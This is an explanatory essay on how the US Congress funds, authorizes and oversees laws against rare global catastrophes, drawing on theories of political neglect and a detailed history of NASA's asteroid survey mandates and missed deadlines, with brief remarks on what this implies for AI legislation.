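# How legislatures have handled low-probability global catastrophes, and what that implies for AI

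## How a legislature acts against a rare disaster

In 2005 the US Congress ordered NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across by 2020. NASA had found about 45% of them by April 2025, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them within about 30 million miles of the Earth's orbit, and one 140 metres across could devastate a region. Legislatures have passed laws to guard against such an impact, and to prepare for pandemics, even though these disasters may not happen in the lifetime of anyone who voted for the laws. In 2022 Congress passed a law on global catastrophes as a class, and lawmakers have since begun to write laws about catastrophic harm from artificial intelligence. How such laws fare depends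 a good deal on budget procedure, which is not specific to asteroids or AI.

### Permission and money

The US Constitution allows the government to spend money only under appropriations made by law. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service report, describes the two kinds of law Congress uses to create and fund programmes. An authorization gives the government authority to act. It can set up an agency or programme, assign it tasks and set the rules, but it provides no money. An appropriation provides the money, normally for one year at a time, by letting an agency commit to payments from the Treasury for stated purposes.

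Authorizations often name a sum, but the committees that write the spending bills may propose less, or nothing. The Congressional Budget Office's *Expired and Expiring Authorizations of Appropriations* (2026) separates the law that creates a programme from the "authorization of appropriations", which indicates to those committees how much lawmakers have in mind. According to Saturno, Congress remains free to provide less, or nothing, even when the authorizing law calls for "not less than" a certain amount.

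The practice of authorizing a programme before funding it comes from House and Senate rules, adopted in 1837 and 1850 respectively, not from the Constitution. A member can object to funding for an unauthorized programme, but the House can waive its rule, and the Senate applies its rule more narrowly. If Congress passes the funding anyway, the appropriation is valid law and is itself enough authority to spend the money.

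The reverse case, in which an agency has a duty but no money for it, is more awkward for the agency. It generally cannot pay for the task with funds that Congress voted for something else, but it still has the duty, because Congress does not repeal a duty merely by failing to fund it. Saturno traces this principle to an 1886 Supreme Court decision.

Congress also usually passes its spending bills late. The financial year begins on 1 October, and when the regular bills are not ready, Congress passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that temporarily funds agencies. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation's *Continuing Resolutions Were Designed to Be Stopgap Measures* puts the average at five a year. When Congress enacted the current stopgap in September 2026, it had passed none of the twelve regular bills for 2027. The stopgap holds agencies at 2026 funding levels through 11 December. Trapnell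 (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, reported that another stopgap was the most likely outcome and that the alternative was the year's third lapse in funding. *Defense Budget* (2026), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, finds that the military had stopgap funding in 37 of the last 49 years and links it to delays and higher costs.

Stopgap spending bills normally bar agencies from starting new programmes. The House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary* lists this bar on "new starts" among the standard provisions. A disaster programme that Congress authorizes in the summer may therefore have to wait for a regular spending bill, while an established one gets roughly last year's sum even if it needs more to meet its deadline.

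Congress provides money faster after a disaster. The Congressional Research Service's *The Appropriations Process* explains that supplemental appropriations add funds during the year, typically for urgent and unforeseen needs such as natural disasters and military operations. Preparing for a catastrophe that has not happened is a weak case for supplemental funds, so it has to compete for money in the ordinary bills. Congress can reduce this yearly competition with an advance appropriation, which provides money now for use in later years.

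An appropriation does not guarantee spending either. The White House budget office releases funds to agencies in portions, and Protect Democracy, a campaign group, accuses the administration of abusing this step. Its *Apportionment Abuses Scorecard* (2026) reports that the office held back $1.9 billion for disaster response until 11 June 2026, less than four months before the financial year ended. A president can also send Congress a special message proposing to withhold money it has already approved. GAO's *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* reviews one such message, dated 25 September 2026.

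### Deadlines, auditors and expiry dates

A deadline lets outsiders check whether an agency is on schedule. After NASA missed its deadline, Congress told it in 2022 to prioritize a new asteroid-hunting telescope and to report every year until it reaches the 90% target. Committees can then question officials at hearings. The House Science Committee's *From Detection to Deflection* (2025) is the briefing paper for one such hearing, held that May partly to check NASA's progress against the 2005 law.

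Auditors supply much of the material for these sessions, and sometimes their findings lead directly to changes. In 2014 NASA's inspector general found that a single full-time employee was overseeing the whole asteroid search. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Assessing NASA's Strategy to Protect Earth from Hazardous Asteroids and Comets*, that audit gave officials the justification they needed to set up a dedicated office in 2016. But auditors cannot fund the staff they recommend, and by mid-2025 the new office was down to one full-time federal employee, with fewer than ten others helping part-time.

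Many laws also contain a sunset, a date on which all or part of the law expires unless Congress renews it. The renewing law is called a reauthorization, and it usually amends the programme as well. Sunsets became common only after the Second World War. Saturno reports that the government's budget director told Congress in 1965 that about 95% of programmes had long-term or indefinite authorizations at the end of the war, but that by 1965 roughly a third of the budget depended on annual renewal. Committees wanted more influence over agencies and spending, and expiry dates gave them regular opportunities to exercise it.

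How much an expiry matters depends on what expires. Many provisions of the main US pandemic preparedness law, first passed in 2006, expired in September 2023 or earlier. Most of these were authorizations of appropriations, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) notes that Congress continued to fund several of the programmes in 2024. But a legal power, such as the authority to reassign state and local staff temporarily during a health emergency, ends at its sunset even if Congress keeps funding related programmes. Congress extended seven provisions with sunset dates by a matter of months, to the end of 2024.

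Congress routinely funds programmes whose authorizations have expired. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) counted 1,447 authorizations of appropriations that had expired before the 2026 financial year began, and linked 512 of them to $494 billion in 2026 appropriations. It identified no appropriation for the other 935, but cautions that some may be receiving money it did not trace. In its count for 2024, the CBO estimated that 49% had expired at least ten years earlier, the oldest in 1980. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower spending, names NASA among the bodies funded this way in *Zombie Programs and a $500 Billion Oversight Failure*, and objects that Congress provides the money without meaningful review. That complaint is fair, but the practice also means that an expired date alone is weak evidence that a programme has ended.

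### Three tests, and an invented programme

A law can be in force but unfunded, or funded but not carried out, so judging whether any of these laws has lasted requires checking all three.

Suppose that in 2030 Congress passes a Supervolcano Watch Act. It requires the US Geological Survey to put instruments on 20 volcanoes by 2045 and to report each year. Through 2035, it also authorizes $40 million a year and allows the Survey to borrow state geologists in an emergency. The programme might then proceed as follows.

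| Year | What happens | In force? | Funded? | Carried out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | A stopgap law bars new activities, and the final spending bill leaves the programme out | Yes | No | No |
| 2033 | Congress appropriates $15 million; the Survey equips four volcanoes | Yes | In part | In part |
| 2036 | The spending authorization and the power to borrow geologists have expired; Congress appropriates $15 million again | In part | In part | In part |
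| 2038 | Congress appropriates the full $40 million, but the White House releases it too late in the year to use | In part | Yes | No |
| 2046 | The deadline has passed with nine volcanoes equipped; the annual reports arrive on time | In part | In part | Reports yes, instruments no |

In 2031 the programme is lawful but has no money. In 2036 its spending authorization has expired, but the work lawfully continues. Congress repeals nothing in these sixteen years, so the Act would be a complete success if judged by a count of repeals. A count of expired authorizations would make it a failure from 2036, even though the Survey is still installing instruments that year. The last row resembles the asteroid law because the duty survives, some money comes, the paperwork is in order, and more than half the task remains.

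### Work, plans and rules for companies

The test of whether a law has been carried out depends on the kind of duty it creates. The 2005 asteroid law ordered a government agency to do physical work, finding asteroids with telescopes, and anyone can compare the number found with the law's 90% target.

A planning duty is less demanding because it requires officials to assess, plan, exercise or report, but not to reduce the risk itself. The 2022 law on global catastrophes, which Congress passed inside the annual defence act, mainly imposes duties of this type. The Secretary of Homeland Security must send four congressional committees an assessment within a year of the law's passage and then every ten years. It has to include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years and a list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones. Officials must also add to federal emergency plans a strategy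 for meeting civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe. They could do all of this on time without making any of the dangers less likely. Planning duties cost little, and a government can pass the third test by delivering a document, so a good score on that test deserves less credit for a planning law than for a law like the asteroid one.

Other laws regulate private companies. A law that makes AI companies publish safety plans or report dangerous incidents puts most of the cost on the companies, so it depends much less on the yearly government budget. It still needs a regulator with staff to read the reports and take offenders to court. Unlike asteroid legislation, it also regulates companies that have a reason to lobby against it. Under the first test, a state law faces the added risk of preemption, meaning that federal law could displace it.

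### What US law counts as a catastrophe

The 2022 law also defines existential risk in the U.S. Code as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction", and global catastrophic risk as the danger of something serious enough to do major damage to civilization worldwide or reverse its progress. Under these definitions, a war that killed most but not all of humanity would be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), who wrote the first assessment under the law at the research organisation RAND, likewise treat extinction as the extreme end of a wider range of outcomes.

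Neither definition gives a number for deaths or probability. The statute refers to threats "with varying likelihood" and lists as examples severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change, and accidents or attacks involving emerging technologies. The list does not name AI, though the last item could include it.

These threats are rare in different ways. Asteroid impacts are rare, but the asteroids that could cause them are well counted. *Newsletter December 2026* (2026), from the European Space Agency's NEO Coordination Centre, reports 43,227 known near-Earth asteroids, and astronomers can survey part of the sky to estimate how many they have yet to find. The House Science Committee estimates that up to 1,000 are larger than one kilometre, about 95% of which have been found, and that up to 25,000 are larger than 140 metres. Astronomers can also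 update the odds that a known asteroid will hit the Earth almost daily. They first gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 1% chance of hitting in 2032, raised that to 3.1% on 18 February 2025, and had cut it to 0.0004% by the end of the month.

Pandemics are rare but they recur. Congress renewed its preparedness law in 2013 after an influenza pandemic and in 2019 after outbreaks of Ebola and Zika, and Covid-19 followed within a year. Past pandemics give a rough idea of how often to expect another, but a much poorer idea of which disease will cause it or how many people it will kill.

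Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent, and researchers can't survey for the danger as astronomers do for asteroids. Estimates therefore rest on argument and expert judgement, and experts disagree widely. Some AI researchers think the danger is much too likely to be called "low-probability", while others put it close to zero.

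## Theories of why rare catastrophes are neglected

People usually learn to manage a danger by experiencing it several times. A catastrophe that comes once in 10,000 years is too rare for this, and one that ends civilization would leave nobody to apply the lesson. Some theories attribute the resulting neglect to human psychology, while others attribute it to elections or the way issues reach a legislature.

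### The tragedy of the uncommons

In the "tragedy of the commons", people who share a fishery or a forest each have reason to take too much, and together they ruin it. Societies often avoid this outcome. The Duke law professor Jonathan Wiener explained that this is because a shared resource tends to run down gradually, so prices rise, people notice, and markets or governments can respond (Wiener 2005, in *Book Reviews*). A sudden and very rare catastrophe happens without these early signs.

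Wiener's *The tragedy of the uncommons* (2016) developed this contrast into a theory with three causes of neglect. One is "unavailability". People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples, and nobody alive can remember a supervolcano eruption. Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) similarly argues that people judge risks by feelings that come from memory, and that nobody remembers an existential catastrophe.

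The next cause is "mass numbing", in which concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims. A million deaths do not feel a thousand times worse than a thousand deaths. This matters for rare catastrophes because the case for preventing them depends on their enormous size making up for their low probability. If people barely feel the extra size, they notice only the low probability.

Wiener's remaining cause is "underdeterrence", or weak liability. The threat of a lawsuit normally makes companies careful, but it works badly when the damage would far exceed the company's assets, or when the disaster would destroy the courts and kill the people who might have sued.

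The public is often more worried than experts about dangers that people have experienced, but Wiener expects experts to be more worried than the public about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best argument for acting early against such catastrophes is that societies cannot learn from them by experience, rather than that the risks are uncertain.

His 2005 review contains a good objection to this. Research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and other psychologists found that people sometimes overestimate rare risks, especially ones they dread, so rarity alone does not guarantee neglect. The theory also cannot easily explain why Congress ordered an asteroid search when no living person had seen an asteroid destroy a city.

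### What a senator stands to lose

Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, put more of the blame on political incentives in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He restated the argument in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), starting with the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. If a tsunami of that size kills 250,000 people once a century, the average toll is 2,500 deaths a year. Governments had not provided sirens, telephoned warnings or lessons for coastal residents, though these would have saved many people and would probably have cost less than the average yearly losses justified.

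Posner's main explanation is that politicians have short horizons. A disaster with a 1% yearly chance has slightly less than a 10% chance of happening in the next ten years, by which time many of today's politicians will have left office. Officials also handle so many matters that they ignore any risk below a certain threshold. When a danger is global, small countries may leave the cost of protection to large ones, and the large ones may hold back to avoid rewarding this. In *Panic & predictability*, a 2006 opinion article in The Jerusalem Post, Posner added that people tend to dismiss low probabilities, which weakens political support for precautions.

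An invented example shows how strong the effect of short horizons could be. Take a disaster that has a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 and would kill 100 million people. Its expected toll is the number of deaths multiplied by the probability:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

The chance that it happens during a senator's six-year term is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁶ ≈ 0.0006, or 0.06%

Now suppose a programme costing $1 billion a year would cut the yearly chance by a tenth. On average it would save 1,000 lives a year, at $1 million each. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people pay to avoid small risks. Someone who pays $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death implicitly values their life at $7 million, which Posner cites as the median estimate for American workers in their prime. By this standard the programme would be worth seven times its cost.

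The senator, by contrast, faces only a 0.06% chance that the disaster will happen during the term if Congress does nothing. The programme would remove a tenth of that risk, so the chance that it prevents a disaster during the term is about 1 in 17,000. Even if voters were certain to remove any senator who had let the disaster happen, the programme would improve the senator's chance of keeping the seat by only about 0.006 percentage points. If spending the $1 billion on roads would improve it by 0.01 points, a senator who cared only about re-election would choose the roads.

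A danger that killed 10,000 people every year would have the same expected toll as the rare disaster, and a programme that cut either toll by a tenth would save the same number of lives on average. But with the steady danger, a senator would face 60,000 deaths in a six-year term and could campaign on having saved 6,000 people. The incentive differs only because the deaths come at a steady rate instead of all at once. Even a senator who serves for thirty years has about a 0.3% chance of seeing the rare disaster. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), a law article on dangerous experiments, similarly argues that politicians have too little reason to consider exotic risks because they are very unlikely to face scrutiny for ignoring them.

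Real senators have other motives, including conviction, reputation and concern for their grandchildren. Taken literally, the calculation also implies that Congress would never pay for protection against a very rare disaster, which is too strong. A weaker version is more believable. If prevention does almost nothing to help members get re-elected, a few committed members may still pass a cheap measure because nobody has much reason to oppose it, but an expensive one will lose to programmes with visible benefits.

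### Rational voters and hidden effort

Posner's account relies partly on voters reasoning badly about probabilities. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, show that underspending can occur without that assumption. In their mathematical model of elections, voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on disaster prevention than is good for voters. They still re-elect those incumbents at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

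This result depends on politicians knowing their own motives and voters not knowing them. A senator who proposes $1 billion a year for flood barriers may want to protect people, or to reward a construction company that helped pay for the campaign. Voters will probably see no great flood in either case, so they can learn little about the senator's motive from the results. If they suspect that big spenders are serving somebody else, an honest senator is politically safer proposing less.

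Fox and Van Weelden, in *Hoping for the best, unprepared for the worst*, model a policymaker who wants to keep the job. The person or group the policymaker serves can't observe the policymaker's ability or actions, so they judge only by outcomes. They would want the policymaker to guard against a crisis that could be catastrophic. But if the crisis is rare enough, the policymaker neglects prevention and works on other things they value, because that work produces results they will see.

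These models prove that underspending can happen under certain assumptions, but they don't show that it does. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2025), a study of public opinion, found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it, even in the groups most opposed. That finding fits poorly with Gailmard and Patty's model, in which voters punish extra spending, although people could favour prevention in a survey and still distrust the senator who proposes it. It conflicts less with Fox and Van Weelden's model, in which people want prevention but cannot tell whether they are getting it.

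The assumption of hidden action fits how agencies carry out a law better than how legislators vote on it. Anyone can look up how a senator voted on a disaster bill, but far fewer people can tell whether an agency has maintained its equipment or trained its staff five years later. If Fox and Van Weelden are right, neglect should be worst after a law passes, when an agency has to carry it out.

### Fear without probability

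Legislatures sometimes spend far too much on unlikely dangers, which theories of pure neglect cannot explain. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that when a risk triggers strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and give little thought to how unlikely it is. In one experiment, when researchers vividly described a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay about the same to eliminate the risk even when it varied tenfold. In another, people demanded about as much money to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one.

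Sunstein, a law professor, sees the same pattern in public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and the anthrax letters of 2001. Zeckhauser and Sunstein call the resulting overreaction "action bias", and think it is especially likely when the people in charge can get credit for responding. This complicates the example of the senator, because politicians who get almost no credit for prevention before a disaster can get a great deal for a dramatic response just afterwards, even if the chance of another disaster has barely changed.

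The response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a plausible case of overreaction. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* puts the cumulative increase in US domestic security spending over the following decade at more than $1 trillion, and argues that the increase was excessive. According to the study, officials concentrated on worst cases and added probabilities that they should have multiplied. If an attack requires three independent steps, each with a 10% chance of success, adding gives 30%, while multiplying gives the correct figure of 0.1%.

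In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein suggests that strong emotion can be useful, since reminding people of cases where things went wrong can overcome neglect. His remedy for excessive fear is to give experts more authority. In *Fear of Democracy* (2005), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object that people's views of risk reflect their cultural values, so an apparent mistake about probability may be a disagreement about how to live. That objection is stronger for guns or nuclear power, where people already have strong loyalties, than for asteroids. It could well apply to AI as the subject becomes more partisan.

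### Focusing events and policy windows

Fear of a catastrophe fades, so it matters what a legislature can pass while people are still afraid. The political scientist John Kingdon studied this in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent "streams": problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, including elections and the public mood.

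A policy window opens when advocates can join the three streams, often after a crisis or a change of government. It usually closes quickly, because attention shifts or officials decide they have done enough. This seldom leaves time to design a good law from scratch, so "policy entrepreneurs", advocates who already have a proposal and are waiting for a problem to attach it to, have an advantage. *The politics of crisis exploitation* describes how opposition politicians and interest groups may also inflate a crisis to promote solutions they already wanted.

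Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines one thing that can open a policy window, the focusing event. Such an event is sudden and fairly rare, and it causes harm or reveals that greater harm is possible later. The harm falls on a particular place or group. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at about the same time, which makes it hard for officials to keep it quiet.

In Birkland's comparison of US disasters, an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for earthquake research and safer buildings. Hurricanes had no comparable group, and debate in Congress after them focused more on relief. An event without prepared advocates may therefore lead to money for victims but little prevention.

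This theory is hard to apply to global catastrophes, because the full-sized event may come only once, and by then it would be too late to legislate. Lawmakers must react to something smaller, such as a near miss, a limited outbreak or a scare. The main US pandemic preparedness law followed a scare about avian influenza, according to the Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank. If a danger produces no smaller events like these, the theory gives little reason to expect a law.

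Focusing events are also easy to find in hindsight. Disasters are so common that almost any safety law follows one within a few years. A fair test has to include disasters that led to no law and laws that passed without a recent disaster.

### The case for spending little

A small budget may be the right one, and Posner proposed a rough way to check, which he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. It divides what the government spends on preventing a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause, which gives the probability implied by the spending. In the example above, 100 million deaths at $7 million each come to $700 trillion. Spending $1 billion a year implies a yearly chance of 1 in 700,000, which is 70 times lower than the true figure of 1 in 10,000, so the government appears to be spending far too little.

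Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, a long review of Posner's book, accepts that such dangers deserve more attention but shows why this check can mislead. The right budget depends on how much safety the next dollar buys. If nothing can reduce the danger, the right amount to spend is zero, however terrible the disaster. If protection is very easy, a small budget may remove the danger. Posner acknowledges this distinction between total and marginal cost, which is why he treats a mismatch between spending and danger only as a clue.

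Parson shows algebraically that a government can spend only a small fraction of the expected loss from a disaster on preventing it without neglecting the risk. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability of disaster by *a*%. The best budget is then *a* times the expected loss that remains. In the example the expected loss is $70 billion a year, so if *a* is 0.01, the government should spend about $700 million a year, or 1% of the expected loss.

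Whether spending on a catastrophe looks too low depends heavily on the inputs, as asteroids show. In the early 2000s NASA spent about $4 million a year on mapping large, dangerous ones. Using Posner's figures, Parson found that this might be about right for a ten-kilometre asteroid that would kill everyone. But Posner had valued each life in that case at only $50,000, for reasons Parson considers unpersuasive. For a two-kilometre asteroid that would kill 1.5 billion people, Posner used $2 million per life. At that value, $4 million a year would be the right amount if the yearly chance of impact were about 1 in 800 million, but the estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000. Even Parson, a critic of Posner's analysis, concluded that the government should do more about asteroids.

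For many other dangers, nobody knows how well the protection works. The imaginary programme looked like a bargain because it cut the chance of disaster by a tenth. If it cut the chance by only a thousandth, it would save ten lives a year on average, at $100 million each, and the money would do far more good elsewhere. Officials cannot learn from experience which of these programmes they have, because either one would almost certainly run for decades without a disaster. An official can therefore reasonably prefer to spend the money on vaccines with measured benefits.

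There are also too many possible catastrophes to guard against them all. Wiener notes that the lower the probability people consider, the more disasters they can imagine, until setting priorities becomes nearly impossible. Precautions can also create new dangers. An attempt to deflect an asteroid, for example, could make the collision worse. Martin and Pindyck argue in *Averting Catastrophes* (2014) that a society facing several potential catastrophes should not judge each one in isolation. Even if each would be worth preventing on its own, preventing all of them may not be worthwhile, because the combined cost would leave people much poorer.

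Expected deaths may, however, understate the stakes. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues that rational people are normally averse to risk, so they should pay more to avoid a small chance of an immense loss than the expected number of deaths suggests. The argument is strong for human extinction, which would also prevent all future lives, but it cannot justify a programme that doesn't reduce the risk.

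### Five predictions

The size of a budget therefore cannot settle whether a legislature is neglecting a danger. The timing of its decisions is better evidence. If lawmakers are weighing costs and benefits sensibly, spending should rise when scientists raise their estimate of the risk or engineers find cheaper protection. The theories of neglect and overreaction lead to different predictions:

1. **Laws follow events.** Most should pass within about two years of a disaster, near miss or scare. Important laws that pass in quiet periods would count against Birkland and Kingdon.
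2. **Money fades between events.** Funding should peak soon after an event and then shrink, even if the danger has not. Steady or growing budgets through long quiet periods would count against this.
3. **Planning duties pass more easily than costly ones.** Legislatures should readily order reports and strategies, but hesitate over equipment, stockpiles and rules that impose large costs. Cato's complaint that federally mandated pandemic plans proliferated is an early sign in favour.
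4. **Dangers with smaller, recurring versions get more.** Pandemic preparedness should attract more money than protection against disasters that nobody has experienced. If an unprecedented danger received generous and lasting funds, Wiener's account would look weaker.
5. **Specialists write the proposals in advance.** The main provisions of a law should exist before the event that gets it passed, and experts should have pushed for them while the public showed little interest. Laws that lawmakers devised from scratch under public pressure would fit Sunstein's account better than Kingdon's.

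## Asteroid survey laws and the missed 2020 deadline

Asteroids are a good test of the theories of neglect because astronomers can count what they have found and Congress has returned to the subject repeatedly since the early 1990s. NASA has worked towards two numerical goals in that time. It reached the goal for asteroids at least a kilometre across about three years late and for very little money, but missed the goal for those at least 140 metres across by a wide margin.

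### The one-kilometre goal

The search began with large asteroids because they could cause a worldwide disaster. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Efforts to Identify Near-Earth Objects and Mitigate Hazards* (2014) gives NASA's estimates for impacts of different sizes. An object more than 140 metres across hits the Earth about once in 5,000 years. It releases as much energy as about 150 million tons of TNT and could devastate a region. An object more than a kilometre across hits about once in a million years, releases several hundred times as much energy and affects the whole planet.

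In January 1992 a NASA workshop published a plan called the Spaceguard Survey, which concluded that astronomers could find most of the kilometre-sized objects within a decade. In July 1994, astronomers watched fragments of comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crash into Jupiter over a week. Some of the dark marks they left were about as wide as the Earth. On 3 August, twelve days after the last impact, the House science committee published a report asking NASA to catalogue, within ten years, every comet and asteroid more than a kilometre across that crosses the Earth's orbit.

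That request never became law because Congress did not pass the NASA authorization bill it came with, H.R. 4489. Congress enacted no NASA authorization between 1992 and 2000. NASA worked instead to a goal it set itself. In March 1998 astronomers warned that an asteroid called 1997 XF11 might hit the Earth in 2028, and withdrew the warning a day later. That May, NASA told Congress it would aim to find 90% of the kilometre-sized objects within ten years, and it set up a programme office the same year.

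NASA announced in September 2011 that astronomers had passed the 90% target, about three years late. By 2014 the figure was about 95%. The search cost about $32 million from 2002 to 2009, or $4 million a year. That total is less than the cost of many single satellites.

These events fit Kingdon's and Birkland's theories well. Specialists had a plan ready in 1992, a comet drew attention to it in 1994, and NASA made its commitment two months after a scare. The comet harmed nobody, but it let people watch an impact, which may have partly overcome the problem Wiener calls unavailability.

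### What Congress ordered in 2005

In 2003 a NASA study team recommended extending the search to objects as small as 140 metres across, again aiming to find 90% of them, and judged that the benefits would exceed the costs. Dana Rohrabacher, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a bill to do this early in 2004. It was named after George E. Brown Jr., the Democrat who had chaired the House science committee in 1994. In December 2004 astronomers briefly gave a newly discovered asteroid, Apophis, a 2.7% chance of hitting the Earth in 2029. Congress passed Rohrabacher's measure a year later as a section of a larger NASA authorization act. The scare may have helped it pass, but the bill and the NASA proposal came first.

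The US Code's *Near-Earth Objects* (2018) reprints the Act, which became law on 30 December 2005. Under the Act, NASA "shall plan, develop, and implement" a survey to detect, track, catalogue and characterize near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across. The target is worded more softly, with "the goal" being to complete 90% of the catalogue within 15 years. NASA had to send Congress a report within a year covering the survey options, a recommended option with a budget, and possible ways to divert an asteroid. It also had to report on activities and spending in the fifth year. The Act has no expiry date, but it specifies no amount of funding and no penalty for missing the goal.

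The new task was much harder. At the same distance, a 140-metre asteroid reflects only about one-fiftieth as much sunlight as a one-kilometre asteroid, because its visible area is that much smaller. The lower size limit also covers about 25 times as many objects. Telescopes that had worked well for the large asteroids would miss most of the small ones unless those passed nearby.

In March 2007, NASA reported to Congress that combinations of telescopes could meet the goal by 2020 for roughly $1 billion, but that it could not afford to start a new programme. It proposed instead to continue the existing search and, where possible, use telescopes built for other purposes.

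The following December, Congress passed an appropriations act for 2008 that ordered another study instead of funding the survey. That study produced the National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010). At the study committee's first meeting, congressional staff asked it to consider whether the survey's goal should change.

The committee concluded that NASA could not meet the deadline, and it blamed both branches of government. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Cannot Meet Congressional Schedule for Finding NEOs Says New NRC Report* quotes the committee's finding that for five years "the administration requested no funds, and the Congress appropriated none" for the new survey. NASA was still spending $4 million a year, which the National Academies' *report examines options for detecting and countering near earth objects* (2010) calls insufficient. To reach 90% by 2030, the committee suggested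 combining a space telescope with suitable ground telescopes if speed mattered most, or using large ground telescopes alone if cost mattered most.

Congress did not lower the goal. In 2017 it amended the Act to require new recommendations with a budget, another analysis of ways to divert an asteroid, an assessment of how to speed up the survey and extend it to smaller objects, and annual progress reports. In 2022 it again ordered annual reports, until NASA reaches the 90% goal. Across four laws, Congress ordered the survey once and at least seven reports, studies or series of reports about it. This supports the prediction that planning duties pass more easily than costly ones.

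### More money, and a meteor

Funding began to rise substantially in 2011. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General, the budget for the search went from $4 million in 2009 to $20.5 million in 2013 and $40 million in 2014.

On 15 February 2013, in the middle of this increase, a meteor 18 metres across exploded 14.5 miles above the Russian city of Chelyabinsk with the force of 30 atomic bombs. It blew out windows, destroyed buildings and injured more than 1,000 people. The budget had already grown fivefold by then, since the 2013 financial year began in October 2012, so the meteor did not cause that growth. It may have contributed to the further doubling in 2014, but the Obama administration was also planning to send astronauts to an asteroid, which gave NASA another reason to look for suitable ones.

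Congress held hearings after Chelyabinsk but did not amend the survey law until four years later. The clearest effects were on planning. NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency ran their first joint exercise for an asteroid impact in April 2013 and had held five by 2025. NASA also wrote formal rules for warning the rest of the government. These applied in January 2025, when the estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth passed 1%. NASA had to notify other parts of the US government, and in its role as coordinator of an international warning network, it also alerted the United Nations.

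The Chelyabinsk asteroid and 2024 YR4 were both smaller than 140 metres, so the 2005 target did not cover them. The 2014 audit cites research suggesting that explosions like the one over Chelyabinsk happen every 30 to 40 years, more often over the ocean than over populated areas. The asteroids most likely to frighten the public are therefore smaller than those Congress told NASA to find. Focusing events like these may increase support for asteroid defence without showing whether the survey is on schedule.

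Funding for asteroid observation stopped growing after Chelyabinsk faded from the news, whereas the second prediction suggests it would have disappeared. The 2025 budget was $41 million, almost the same as in 2014 and roughly a quarter less after inflation. NASA's total spending on planetary defence grew to $135.5 million in 2023, but much of that went on spacecraft.

The search had management problems as well as money problems in 2014. The manager in charge oversaw 64 grants, purchase orders and other awards in 2013, and managers could not tell the auditors what resources the programme needed. NASA gave one observatory programme $6.5 million over five years even though its ability to find asteroids had declined steeply.

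### How much astronomers have found

Survey completeness is the number of objects found divided by the estimated total. The Act measures the goal against "statistically predicted populations", so the percentage can change when astronomers revise the estimate, even if they find nothing new. The usual estimate is about 25,000 objects of at least 140 metres, so astronomers must find about 22,500 to reach 90%.

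Official figures conflict on what share of these objects NASA had found by 2014. An audit that year put it at about 10%, but a newer audit by the NASA Office of Inspector General gives 24% for September 2014 and doesn't explain the difference. The 24% figure fits the discovery rates much better. The newer audit reports that astronomers found nearly 500 such objects in 2014 and about 400 in 2024. At those rates, they would have found between 4,200 and 5,300 from September 2014 to April 2025, when the total reached 45% of an estimated 25,000, or about 11,250. That leaves between 5,950 and 7,050 found by September 2014, or 24% to 28%. Starting from 10%, astronomers would have needed to find more than 800 a year. NASA may have used a much higher estimate of the total in 2014, or the 10% may have been wrong.

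The table shows how long the search would take if it continued at each date's pace. The last row assumes that astronomers have kept finding 400 a year since April 2025.

| Date | Objects found | Share of 25,000 | Finds per year | Years left to reach 90% | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2014 | about 6,000 | 24% | 500 | 33 | 2047 |
| September 2019 | 8,788 | 35% | 500 | 27 | 2047 |
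| April 2025 | about 11,250 | 45% | 400 | 28 | 2053 |
| December 2026 (estimate) | about 11,900 | 48% | 400 | 26 or 27 | 2053 |

In 2019, 8,788 of an estimated 22,500 objects had been found. At 500 a year, finding the remaining 13,712 would take a little over 27 years. The survey was probably about 37% complete when the deadline passed at the end of 2020. The pace has dropped since then, so the expected finishing date has moved further away.

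The drop has ordinary causes, such as aging equipment. Ground telescopes have found 97% of the known objects of this size, and the instruments and sites NASA uses for surveys are on average more than 21 years old. One of the main observatories, Pan-STARRS in Hawaii, needs to replace two old cameras, and manufacturers no longer supply some of its spare parts. Staff at another, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona, told the auditors that many colleagues may soon retire and that their grants do not cover training for successors. ESA's NEO Coordination Centre reports that in late 2026, discoveries of near-Earth asteroids of all sizes were running a few hundred behind the previous year's.

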